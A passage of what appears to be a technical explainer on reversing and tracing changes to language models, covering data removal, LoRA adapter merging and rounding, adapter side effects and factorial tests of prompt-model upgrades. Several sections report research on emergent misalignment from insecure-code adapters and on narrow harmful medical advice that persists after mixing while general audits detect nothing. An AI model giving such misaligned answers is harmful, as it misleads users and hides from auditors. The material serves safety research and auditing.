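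To find more such pairs, the researchers took 150 prompts that set off the behavior. For each prompt, they ran a harmful answer and a harmless one through the earlier checkpoint and calculated the difference in activations. They averaged these differences to get a direction for the behavior. They then calculated the difference between the accepted and rejected answers in every training pair in the same way, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched that direction.

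They then removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeated the preference training. In a separate run, they switched the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs. OpenAI's reward audit did not include this causal test. The table shows percentages for the version with 7 billion weights.

| Version | Harmful answers | Math problems solved | Instructions followed | Safe requests refused |
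|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | Near 0 | 53.8 | 65.2 | 14.4 |
| After preference training | 7.6 | 72.5 | 70.9 | 6.8 |
| Retrained, top 30,000 pairs removed | 2.9 | 72.9 | 71.7 | 9.2 |
| Retrained, top 30,000 pairs switched | 1.7 | 68.2 | 73.7 | 11.2 |
| Retrained, 30,000 random pairs switched | 5.0 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 10.8 |

Going back to the earlier checkpoint would have removed almost all the harmful answers but lowered the math score by nearly 19 points. Retraining without the suspected pairs removed most of the harmful answers with no measurable loss in math or instruction following. Refusals of safe requests rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance.

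Removing 30,000 random pairs left the harmful rate at 6.7%, so the choice of pairs mattered. The results of switching are harder to interpret, because switching random pairs also lowered the harmful rate, to 5.0%. It lowered the math score about as much as switching the suspected pairs did, so that drop probably came from reversing so many labels, regardless of which pairs they belonged to.

The evidence for this ranking method is weaker. With only 3,000 pairs removed, it lowered the harmful rate to 5.1%, compared with 3.5% when a language model rated the answers for toxicity. The published error margins cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs. Harmful rates in the three runs with randomly removed pairs ranged from 6.7% to 8.2%, so differences of about one percentage point between methods may be due to chance.

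A coarser edit reduced the harmful rate the most. The dataset recorded which of the 20 language models had written each answer, and some had written a disproportionate share of the suspicious ones. Using a variant of the ranking method, Xiao and Aranguri removed all the data from the four most overrepresented models and retrained. The harmful rate fell to 1.2%, and the math score was 74.2%.

Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 of computing time, excluding the retraining. The main obstacle to repeating the experiment with other models is getting their post-training data and intermediate checkpoints. According to Xiao and Aranguri, the OLMo models are the only recent, competitive open models whose developers have released both.

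## Detaching a LoRA adapter: when the undo is exact

Xiao and Aranguri had to retrain OLMo 2 to remove one behavior while keeping the rest of its training. A LoRA adapter stores a change separately from the model's own weights, so developers can remove the adapter without retraining. This restores the base model exactly, as long as the adapter has stayed separate. But developers often merge the adapter into the base model before release, and removing the change after that may be only approximate.

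### How an adapter stores a change

A language model contains many matrices of weights, and an adapter can cover some or all of them. In the notation of *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), each matrix with an adapter becomes

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

- W is the base model's matrix, which stays frozen during training.
- A and B are the two small matrices that training adjusts. A has r rows and as many columns as W. B has as many rows as W and r columns.
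- r is the rank, a number the developer chooses.
- α is a constant that sets the strength of the update.

The product BA has the same dimensions as W, and it is a sum of r rank-one updates like the one used to edit a single fact. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A and B contain 65,536 numbers each, so the adapter stores 131,072 numbers for this matrix, 1/128 as many as W.

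By default, the software described in Hugging Face's *LoRA* sets B to zero before training. BA is then also zero, so a new adapter has no effect on the model. Any later difference between the base and adapted models comes from training the adapter.

### Switching an adapter on and off

When the adapter is separate, the model calculates Wx and (α/r)B(Ax) for an input x and adds the results, without ever calculating W′. To remove the adapter, the software leaves out the second term. W never changed, so nothing has to be reversed.

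Hugging Face's software for running models can hold several adapters in memory at once. One command activates a particular adapter and another disables all of them, according to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*. A server can also apply a different adapter to each request. In vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, the client puts the adapter's name in the request field that normally holds the model's name. The server can process that request in parallel with requests for the base model and other adapters.

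Because each request names its adapter, an operator can roll out a new adapter gradually, sending it 1% of requests and the old one the rest. If the new adapter causes a regression, the operator can change the name in those requests back to the old one without restarting the server. By comparison, OpenAI needed about a day to replace GPT-4o's weights. Logging the adapter name with each request would also let the operator trace a bad answer to the version that produced it. vLLM can load new adapters while it is running, but its developers warn against using this feature in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment.

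The undo is exact only for the weights, so any notes an agent saved while the adapter was active remain. Detaching also removes all of the adapter's effects on the model, so if it gave the model both a useful format and a bad habit, an operator can't remove just the habit.

Keeping the adapter separate also makes the model slower. *Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) found that prompts took 5.6% longer to process and text took 24% longer to generate, though only in a single run. Merging avoids this slowdown and produces an ordinary checkpoint that any compatible server can load.

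### Rounding in a merged checkpoint

Subtracting (α/r)BA from W′ to undo a merge may not recover the original weights exactly, because computers store weights with limited precision. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, the gap between neighboring values is about 0.4% to 0.8% of the weight's size, so larger weights have wider gaps. The sum of a weight and its update usually falls between two values, and the software rounds it to the nearer one.

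The table follows three weights through a merge and a later subtraction. The operator calculates with higher precision but stores each result in bf16.

| Base weight | Update | Exact sum | Stored after merging | Stored after subtracting the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.01007 | 0.00007 |
| 0.75 | 0.003 | 0.753 | 0.7539 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.001 | 0.751 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

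In the first row, the nearest bf16 values to 0.0101 are about 0.01007 and 0.01013. The software stores 0.01007, which is a tiny rounding error relative to the merged weight. Subtracting 0.01 leaves about 0.00007, so the same error makes the recovered weight roughly 30% smaller than the original.

Subtraction recovers the weight of 0.75 in the other two rows because the gaps around it are the same before and after the merge. Subtraction can fail when an update moves a weight into a range with wider gaps, which mostly happens to weights that start close to zero. Errors this small may not noticeably change the model's answers, but the operator would have to test the result instead of relying on an exact undo.

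In the third row, the update is less than half the gap between values, so the merged weight is the same as the base weight and this part of the training has no effect. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, found that this happened to nearly all the weights covered by an adapter for NVIDIA's 120-billion-weight Nemotron-3.5. They had kept the update small on purpose, to improve the model's actions as a coding agent without disturbing its reasoning. The median update was 1.5% of the gap, and only 2.6% of the updates were large enough to move a weight to another value.

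Those few updates were the largest, so about 34% of the total change survived, measured by its norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes). When Sandha and colleagues merged the same adapter into a version of the model that stores weights in eight or four bits, only 7% survived. The rounded change also pointed in a very different direction from the change the adapter had learned.

To deal with this, they rounded the weights at every training step, so that training optimized the rounded model they would release. The released bf16 model scored 69.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 60.7% for the base. An ordinary adapter trained on the same data kept the same share of its update after merging but lost most of its benchmark gain, so rounding during training made the surviving part of the update more useful without making more of it survive.

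*Sol-H3* (2026) separates the rounding of stored weights from other numerical errors in a video model. Merging an adapter into bf16 weights changed the model's prediction by 35.26% relative to keeping the adapter separate. Storing the merged weights in 32 bits reduced the difference to 6.24%. Both figures come from one input at one step of video generation, and they don't measure how much worse the video looked.

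### Three of 51 merged checkpoints matched

In October 2026, Gupta, Zhang and Jin tested how much merging changes a language model's answers (*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*). They had trained adapters to stop two small models from following misleading hints, such as "I believe the answer is B". Before looking at the results, they decided that a merged checkpoint could stand in for the unmerged one only if the two gave the same answer to at least 99% of 3,406 test prompts. Three overall rates also had to differ by no more than two percentage points each: following the hint used in training, following other kinds of hint, and accuracy without a hint.

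Only 3 of 51 checkpoints passed. The table shows three of the training methods, each run three times per model. A positive change means the merged model followed misleading hints more often.

| Model | Training method | Same answers | Change, trained hint | Change, other hints | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Imitating its own answers without hints | 97.2–98.3% | −1.0 points | −0.1 points | 0 of 3 |
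| Gemma 2 2B | Matching attention patterns | 98.7–99.1% | +0.2 points | −0.2 points | 2 of 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Reinforcement learning | 92.4–94.3% | +3.3 points | +5.9 points | 0 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Imitating its own answers without hints | 97.2–98.3% | +1.0 points | +0.5 points | 0 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Matching attention patterns | 97.9–98.5% | −0.1 points | −0.2 points | 0 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reinforcement learning | 94.8–95.2% | +1.3 points | +2.5 points | 0 of 3 |

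Most checkpoints failed because individual answers changed, even though their overall rates stayed close. Agreement of 97% means about 100 answers differed, and the lowest agreement, 92.4%, means about 260 did. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling cannot explain the differences. Some of the differences could come from small numerical variation between runs, which a null test on the unmerged checkpoints would measure.

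Merging weakened the effect of reinforcement learning on both models. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the reinforcement learning update was small and spread over many weights, so rounding removed much of it. They reran nearly all their experiments with separate adapters. They had also used merged checkpoints to choose learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. When they chose again with separate adapters, two of the ten rates changed.

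Other researchers found little difference after merging. Northen and Wang (2026), in *Teach reality, not ethics*, trained models to avoid ecologically harmful decisions under pressure. Their version of Qwen3.6-27B made 3 harmful decisions out of 300 with a separate adapter and 2 after merging, compared with 105 for the base model. In *BYOD*, Kuiper and Bagheri (2026) used adapters of rank 1,024 to make language models fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. They describe their merged Llama model as broadly similar to the unmerged one.

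The size of the updates may explain some of this disagreement. In the Nemotron experiment, 7% of the update would have survived a merge early in training, when the update was smallest, and 38% at the end. An adapter that changes how a model generates text probably needs much larger updates than one that corrects a few habits. But answers can also change while the totals stay similar, as happened with most of Gupta and colleagues' checkpoints.

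### Reversing a merge in a 4-bit model

Rounding is a bigger problem in 4-bit models, which operators use to save memory. In the NVFP4 format, each weight is a 4-bit code multiplied by a scale that it shares with 15 other weights. Apart from its sign, a code can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. With a scale of 0.01, the codes 2, 3 and 4 represent 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. If an adapter adds 0.002 to a weight of 0.03, the sum is 0.032, which rounds back to 0.03.

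The usual way to merge an adapter into a 4-bit model is to convert the model's 4-bit codes to ordinary numbers, add the update and round the result to 4 bits again. Li and colleagues found that this can delete most of what the adapter learned. For one adapter on Llama 3.1 8B, they checked 140,000 blocks of weights. In 99.4% of them, the closest 4-bit match to the base plus the update was the base itself.

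The researchers compared ordinary merging with two methods that take rounding into account during training. QAT-LoRA trains an adapter on the weights after rounding them to 4 bits. Scale-QLoRA, their own method, keeps all the codes fixed and trains only the scales, rounding them to values the format can store. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on four tasks. The second row is calculated from the losses they reported.

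| Version | Bank customers' questions | General requests | News topics | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.2% | 60.1% | 76.3% | 62.4% |
| Ordinary adapter, separate | 93.0% | 97.7% | 93.7% | 70.4% |
| Ordinary adapter, merged | 55.6% | 68.4% | 80.4% | 60.7% |
| QAT-LoRA, merged | 93.0% | 97.7% | 94.1% | 71.3% |
| Scale-QLoRA, merged | 93.7% | 97.6% | 94.3% | 69.2% |

Ordinary merging did much less damage to two larger models in a different 4-bit format, where the biggest loss was 3.6 points.

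QAT-LoRA and Scale-QLoRA worked about equally well after merging, but only Scale-QLoRA's merge was reversible. A QAT-LoRA merge changed 7.4% of the bytes that hold the codes. Different original values can end up with the same code, so the merged file doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the base. With Scale-QLoRA, the merge leaves the codes unchanged, so an operator only has to restore the scales. If the merge raised a block's scale from 0.010 to 0.011, for example, subtracting 0.001 restores every weight in that block.

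Li and colleagues recovered the base checkpoint of Llama 3.1 8B byte for byte, all 6.0 GB, by subtracting the rounded change that the merge had applied. When they instead subtracted the unrounded change from training, 0.61% of the bytes that hold the scales came out wrong. An operator therefore has to keep a record of the rounded change, which took 1.7 GB in this case. Training with this method can also be unstable. Two runs for database queries on a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 70.2% and 51.8%.

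A simpler remedy is to keep the original base checkpoint and the adapter as separate files, even if the server runs a merged copy. This works with any kind of adapter and any number format. To undo the merge, the operator loads the base. If the model had several adapters, the operator can build a new merged copy without the unwanted one, though removing it may change how the others behave. In the EvoUndo experiments on agent edits, restoring saved values also worked better than calculating how to reverse a change.

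Keeping a second full checkpoint takes storage, and loading it takes time. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, loading a different 4-bit checkpoint from disk took 194 seconds, while overwriting the scales of a model already in memory took 0.059 seconds. Scale-QLoRA can therefore save space and time, but an operator can get an exact undo without it.

### An adapter belongs to one base version

An adapter is a correction to one particular set of weights. If the developer of the base model replaces W with a new matrix of the same dimensions, the adapter can still be added, but nobody trained that combination. It may behave well, badly or much like the new base. If the dimensions differ, the adapter can't be added.

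Apple dealt with this by tying each adapter to one version of its model. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes how Apple let app developers train LoRA adapters for its on-device language model that year. Apple's documentation required them to train a new adapter for every new version of the base model, a requirement that a developer repeats in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum. If an app had no adapter for the version on a user's device, it got an error. This is inconvenient, but it prevents an app from silently running an untested combination of adapter and model.

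To restore an earlier behavior, an operator needs both the old adapter and the base version it was trained on. Upgrading the base makes a regression harder to trace because the operator has to replace the adapter at the same time. Comparing the two base models without adapters would show how much of the change was already present in the new base.

Developers who build on another company's model may not be able to go back. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* warns that the last release of the training toolkit, version 26.0.0, does not work with version 27 or later of Apple's operating systems. When the developer on the forum asked for an updated toolkit, the reply was that Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27. An app that relied on an adapter would lose the trained behavior on updated devices, even if its developer changed nothing.

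## Tracing a behavior to one adapter, and what else that adapter changes

Detaching a separate adapter restores the base model exactly, so an engineer can test whether the adapter causes a behavior by running the same inputs with it on and off and comparing the answers. This takes two runs of an evaluation and no training. To test one part of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, by contrast, OpenAI would have had to train another model.

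### The on-off test

Everything else has to stay the same in both runs, including the base model, system prompt and sampling settings. The engineer should also run a null test to allow for chance differences. The adapter should stay unmerged, because Gupta and colleagues found that merging can itself change answers.

The engineer can also test the adapter at intermediate strengths by adding a multiplier s to the earlier formula:

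W′ = W + s(α/r)BA

At s = 0 the adapter is off, and at s = 1 it has its full trained strength. Changing the multiplier s requires no further training. If the behavior becomes more common as s rises, that supports the result of the on-off test.

The increase can be sudden, though. Suppose a model opens its answer with either a compliment or a plain statement. Without the adapter, the compliment's raw score is 2 points lower than the statement's, and the adapter at strength s adds 4s points to it. If the software samples at random, compliments appear in 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% of answers at strengths of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If it always takes the higher-scoring option, compliments jump from 0% to 100% of answers as the strength passes 0.5.

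Lowering an adapter's strength may reduce its side effects while keeping its benefits. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) tested this with 24 finished adapters. A rule based on separate calibration data chose the highest strength that kept the estimated risk of regressions at or below 10%. It left 17 adapters at full strength and lowered six to 0.75 and one to 0.5. This reduced regressions but did not meet the study's full risk criterion.

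A positive on-off test shows that the adapter causes the behavior on this base model, for inputs like those tested. It does not identify the training examples responsible, or even show that their content mattered. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small adapters on synthetic documents illustrating the principles in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They trained control adapters on similar documents about careful work, with no ethical content. The constitution adapters made a small Qwen model better at resisting attempts to extract harmful answers, while the control adapters made it worse. A simple on-off test of a constitution adapter would have understated the effect of the principles, because training on similar documents without them reduced the model's resistance.

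### Small adapters with broad effects

A LoRA adapter that is easy to detach can still affect many kinds of answers while it is attached. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared LoRA adapters with a simpler kind that learns one shift for all inputs. The part of a LoRA adapter's effect that was common to all inputs pointed largely in the same direction as this shift, with a cosine similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.06 for untrained LoRA adapters. An adapter that pushes every input in a similar direction can affect requests unlike its training data.

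The best-known example of such a side effect is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it by training models on 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security flaws. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, used the same data to train adapters of four different ranks for Qwen2.5-32B. They asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, collected 800 answers with each adapter, and had another model judge them.

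| Adapter rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

The smallest adapter had the largest side effect. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that an adapter this small cannot easily learn only the narrow coding habit, so training strengthens the base model's existing general tendency toward harmful answers. A larger adapter has room to learn the habit separately.

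This pattern may not hold for other models. In the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. The exact rates are also uncertain, since the rate for rank 32 was 3.4% when the researchers pooled several training runs. The insecure code does seem to cause the misalignment, because adapters trained on secure answers to the same coding requests produced almost none.

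Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built 12 sets of harmful examples, one for each combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They trained an adapter on each set and tested it on all 12. Misalignment spread easily to other subjects but less easily to other tasks. An operator who suspects an adapter trained on bad medical advice should therefore test it on financial advice too, and a test made up of summaries could miss the problem.

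Adapters trained on harmless data have side effects too. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025), an adapter trained on coding improved math, but one trained on math did not improve coding. Adapters also carried answer-length patterns over to other tasks. Side effects can be small, however. *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026) produced adapters for Qwen3-8B that improved performance in their own domain and left general abilities near those of the base model. The researchers tried many training settings and kept the five runs that beat the base model on every task, so an arbitrary choice of settings might have done worse. Low effective learning rates seemed to matter most.

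### Trained and untrained behaviors fade at different rates

Lowering an adapter's strength may not weaken all its effects equally. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied adapters trained to give bad medical or financial advice. Each had a narrow behavior it was trained for and a broad misalignment that nobody had trained directly. They mixed each adapter with a second one:

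ΔW = (1 − λ)ΔW₁ + λΔW₂

ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ are the weight changes the two adapters make, and λ is the second adapter's share. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained, as a percentage of its original rate. The second adapter was either harmless or misaligned in the same broad way.

| Share of second adapter | Qwen2.5-14B, harmless | Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless | Llama 3.1 8B, misaligned |
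|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 89% | 77% | 92% |
| 20% | 62% | 91% | 45% | 86% |
| 30% | 37% | 83% | 19% | 88% |
| 40% | 10% | 96% | 5% | 83% |
| 50% | 1% | 95% | 1% | 92% |

The narrow behavior lasted longer than the broad misalignment. When the harmless adapter made up 40% of the mixture, the medical adapter on Qwen kept 10% of its broad misalignment and 37% of its harmful medical behavior. The difference was statistically significant in 22 of 28 comparisons and never significant in the opposite direction. An auditor who tests such a mixture with general questions could find nothing wrong even though it still gives harmful medical advice. Scaling an adapter down without mixing in another had a similar effect, so general questions could also miss the narrow behavior of an adapter run at half strength.

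Zhou and Rodolà also kept only the largest quarter of the weight changes in an adapter for Qwen, which preserved 74% of the broad misalignment and 86% of the narrow behavior. Keeping a random quarter preserved neither. Both behaviors therefore depend mainly on the larger changes, but they overlap too much for an operator to delete one and keep the other.

Another of their experiments shows why it can be hard to trace a behavior to one source of training data. They examined adapters that answer questions about another model's activations, and tested them on models that were hiding a secret word. Two adapters, each trained on a different task, found the word no more than 9.5% of the time, but one trained on both tasks found it 23.7% of the time, though neither task involved finding secret words. No weighted mixture of the first two adapters exceeded 12.6%. An engineer who tested the two data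 sources separately would have missed most of their joint effect.

### Several adapters in one model

Public libraries offer many adapters for the same base model, and developers often merge several to combine their skills. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) tested four such adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on math, code, general language tasks and medicine. GSM8K has 1,319 school math problems and HumanEval has 164 programming problems. A dash means no score was reported.

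| Version | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70.7% | 62.8% |
| Math adapter alone | 66.0% | – |
| General adapter alone | 65.4% | – |
| Medical adapter alone | 72.3% | – |
| Code adapter alone | – | 59.8% |
| All four at full strength | 60.3% | 44.5% |
| All four at half strength | 70.5% | 56.1% |
| Math at −0.5, the others at full strength | 67.2% | 55.5% |

Naive merging, which adds all four updates at full strength, lowered the GSM8K score by 10.5 points and the HumanEval score by 18.3. The single-adapter scores suggest that interference between the adapters doesn't explain all of the GSM8K loss. Alone, the math adapter lowered the GSM8K score by 4.7 points and the general adapter lowered it by 5.3, while the medical adapter raised it by 1.6. Aharon and colleagues describe the code adapter as neutral. These effects add up to a loss of 8.4 points, and chance could explain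 the remaining 2.1.

The loss on HumanEval is harder to trace because the code adapter alone lost only 3.0 points and the other three have no separate HumanEval scores. Subtracting half of the math adapter's update, instead of adding all of it, raised the HumanEval score by 11.0 points (last row of the table). The math adapter therefore seems to have caused much of the loss, either by itself or in combination with the others.

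Before merging, Aharon and colleagues checked that each adapter was made for the right base model and changed the weights by more than a trivial amount. One rejected adapter was advertised for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file listed Llama 3. A merge that included it lost 21.7 points on GSM8K. Replacing it with an adapter that passed the checks reduced the loss to 9.2 points in the same series of tests. An on-off test would have identified this adapter as a cause of the damage, but the reason was visible only in its configuration file. Of 80 randomly chosen public adapters, only 7.5% passed both checks.

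Adapters may interfere less with each other when the software chooses them separately for each input. In *LoRA on the Go* (2025), about 84% of the selected pairs did not push a model's activations in opposing directions. Side effects are still possible, because two adapters that push in the same direction can exaggerate a behavior.

Merging can also bring back a behavior that one of the adapters suppresses. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (Zou, 2026) trained two rank-16 adapters for Qwen3-14B, one on medical texts and the other to follow instructions. As the medical adapter's share of the merge increased, the model began to write out its reasoning despite being prompted to give only the final answer. Instruction following did not decline steadily with the merge ratio, so testing the two adapters separately would not have predicted how every mixture behaved.

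The experiment doesn't show that the medical adapter alone was responsible. Zou made the two adapters' shares add up to one, so increasing the medical adapter's share also weakened the instruction adapter. Keeping the instruction adapter at full strength while varying the other would have separated these effects. The paper reports 3 to 15 times as much visible reasoning after merging, but this figure compares the medical adapter alone with the instruction adapter alone. The medical training data may also have contained written-out reasoning, in which case the adapter could have introduced the habit instead of reviving it.

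When merging adapters improves a model, what the adapters learned may not be the reason. In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) merged selections from 958 public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B with an adapter trained for the task at hand. The choice of public adapters mattered little, and adapters filled with random numbers worked about as well. Before crediting an improvement to what an adapter learned, an engineer should therefore test a random adapter in its place.

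### Removing one adapter from a set

If the adapters are separate, removing one leaves the weights of the others unchanged. But adapters can interact, as the edits in AHE do, so removing one may not simply reverse the effect it has on its own.

Removing a harmless adapter can make a model more dangerous. In Zhou and Rodolà's experiment, an equal mixture of a misaligned adapter and a harmless one showed almost no broad misalignment. If an operator removed the harmless adapter and restored the misaligned one to full strength, the misalignment would return. Anthropic had a similar problem in 2025, when removing a workaround exposed a bug that the workaround had masked.

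Part of that effect would come from the change in strength. Many merging methods give adapters shares that add up to one. If four adapters each have a 25% share and the operator removes one, rescaling the other three raises their shares to about 33%, so the operator has changed all four. Leaving the remaining shares at 25% makes it easier to see what the removal did.

An engineer can test all 16 combinations of four adapters without training anything. Testing just ten of them is still informative: the base model, the full set, each adapter alone, and the full set without each adapter in turn. If removing an adapter from the full set does not reverse the effect it had alone, that adapter interacts with at least one of the others.

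### Comparing prompts, adapters and full fine-tuning

An operator who wants to add a behavior may be able to choose between a prompt, an adapter and full fine-tuning, which changes all the model's weights. To compare their side effects fairly, a researcher would adjust each method until all three produced the behavior equally often, then measure what else had changed. No published experiment seems to have done this for all three.

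The closest is the benchmark by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They used 23 methods, including all three of these, to make two Gemma models express particular concepts, and measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, math, safety and other qualities. But they tested full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts, and the other methods on 500. Their main finding is that no method of *activation steering* (changing a model's activations as it runs) expressed the concepts more strongly than a good prompt without causing more side effects.

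Lowet and Kurzeja compared prompts with adapters, but not with full fine-tuning. Both helped the model resist harmful requests in short conversations. When a long text separated the system prompt from the request, the prompt stopped helping and could make the model less resistant than with no prompt. The adapters kept working, but at full strength the most effective ones raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points, somewhat more than prompts did. They also lowered scores in coding and tool use.

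Adapters and full fine-tuning can perform similarly on the task they were trained for but have very different side effects. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared them at classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, and found only a small difference when the training data, model size and adapted layers were the same. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, full fine-tuning on insecure code produced misaligned answers 0.3% of the time, compared with 3.4% for rank-32 adapters. But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised the rate to about 22%, so the training data can matter even more than the method.

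## Prompt and model changed together: separating the two effects

Switching an adapter on and off isolates its effect because the prompt and the base model stay the same. In an upgrade, however, operators often replace the prompt and the model together, because they write prompts to suit a particular model. If answers then get worse, comparing the system before and after the upgrade measures the combined effect of both changes, but not how much each contributed.

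*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes two such upgrades at Tursio, a company that sells a search tool for business databases. Tursio built the tool on GPT-4-32k, which OpenAI retired with a year's notice. It moved to GPT-4.5-preview, which OpenAI soon retired with three months' notice, and then to GPT-4.1. With its old prompts, the tool passed all of Tursio's tests on GPT-4-32k, 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview and 98% on GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and, for example, no longer sorted results by date when a user asked about a trend "over time". After Tursio rewrote the prompts with more explicit rules, the tool again passed every test.

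The new model broke some tests and the new prompts repaired them, so someone who compared only the original and final systems would have seen 100% both times and missed both changes. Tursio did not report how the new prompts performed on GPT-4-32k, so it is unclear whether they are better in general or only suit GPT-4.1. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) describes the same problem for scaffolds, or harnesses. If researchers use a scaffold on only one benchmark, they cannot separate its general effect from its interaction with that benchmark.

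### Four combinations

Testing every combination of the old and new prompts and models, which statisticians call a *factorial design*, separates the two effects. One prompt change and one model change give four combinations. The table shows invented scores for each, as the percentage of tasks completed.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 90 | 92 |
| New prompt | 88 | 84 |

The upgrade lowered the score from 90 to 84. The new prompt costs 2 points on the old model and 8 on the new one. The new model gains 2 points with the old prompt and loses 4 with the new one. The interaction effect is

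I = 84 − 92 − 88 + 90 = −6

If the two changes acted independently, the new prompt would lower the score by 2 points on either model, and the upgraded system would score 90. It scores 84, so the whole loss comes from combining the two changes.

The effect attributed to each change depends on the order in which the engineer considers them. If the prompt changes first, its effect is −2 and the model's is −4. If the model changes first, its effect is +2 and the prompt's is −8. Averaging over both orders gives −5 for the prompt and −1 for the model, which add up to the total loss of 6. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint result among several contributors.

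The average is a reasonable summary of blame, but a poor guide to what to undo. A share of −1 for the model might suggest that reverting the model would gain one point, when it would gain four. The operator should look at the four scores instead:

| Action | Resulting score |
|---|---|
| Keep both changes | 84 |
| Revert only the model | 88 |
| Revert both | 90 |
| Revert only the prompt | 92 |

Reverting only the prompt is better than reverting both the prompt and the model, because it keeps the new model's two-point gain. An operator who reverted both would get the old score back and might never discover the gain.

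An interaction can also depend on how the engineer measures the effect. Suppose another prompt raises one model's score from 80% to 90% and a better model's from 90% to 95%. The better model gains fewer points, which counts as an interaction. But the prompt halves both models' error rates, so there is no interaction if the engineer measures the effect as a ratio of error rates. The interaction in the main example appears on both measures, since the new prompt raises the old model's error rate from 10% to 12% and doubles the new model's from 8% to 16%.

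Anthropic ran a small factorial test when it measured the effect of Claude Code's length limit on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It found a 3% drop on both models, with no sign of an interaction between the limit and the model.

### Finding what broke each item

An engineer can use the same design to trace individual negative flips, which are items the system got right before the upgrade and wrong after it. The engineer runs each of these items with the old prompt on the new model and with the new prompt on the old model.

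| Old prompt, new model | New prompt, old model | Cause of the flip | What fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | New prompt | Reverting the prompt |
| Wrong | Right | New model | Reverting the model |
| Right | Right | The two together | Reverting either |
| Wrong | Wrong | Each change alone is enough | Reverting both |

The last two rows match the two invented cases for Grok's instructions, one where both lines were needed and one where a single line was enough. Because some items flip by chance, the engineer should repeat all four combinations several times before assigning a cause. The engineer also has to test the mixed combinations on items that did not flip, since a partial revert could break some of them.

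### One model update, two prompts

Real updates can interact with prompts at least as strongly as in the invented example. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with human judgments. They replaced the model while keeping two prompting methods fixed. In UMBRELA, the model grades the passage directly. In EXAM, the model rates how well the passage answers a list of questions, and those ratings are then converted into a grade.

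After the switch from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, 4.8% of items went from right to wrong under UMBRELA and 11.5% under EXAM, even though the average score rose under both methods on both of the study's datasets. An operator who watched only the average would have approved the update with either method, and would not have seen that it broke more than twice as many items with EXAM.

The table shows the share of grades that exactly matched the human grades on the 2019 dataset. The last column is the change under EXAM minus the change under UMBRELA.

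| Model update | UMBRELA | EXAM | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 42.7% to 47.6% | 44.8% to 52.2% | +2.5 points |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 39.0% to 45.1% | +26.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3.5-9B | 42.8% to 36.1% | 15.2% to 56.4% | +48.0 points |

GPT-5 Mini was a much worse judge than its predecessor with the UMBRELA prompt but a better one with the EXAM prompt. On the 2020 dataset, it gained only one point with EXAM and again lost more than 20 with UMBRELA. Testing with either prompt alone could not have shown whether the new model was better at the task.

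Yu and colleagues say that 28.0% of GPT-4o Mini's correct judgments were lost under UMBRELA, but this figure only makes sense as a share of all items. The old model was right on about 58% of items, so losing 28% of those would lower the score by at most 16 points, and the score fell by 20 to 22.

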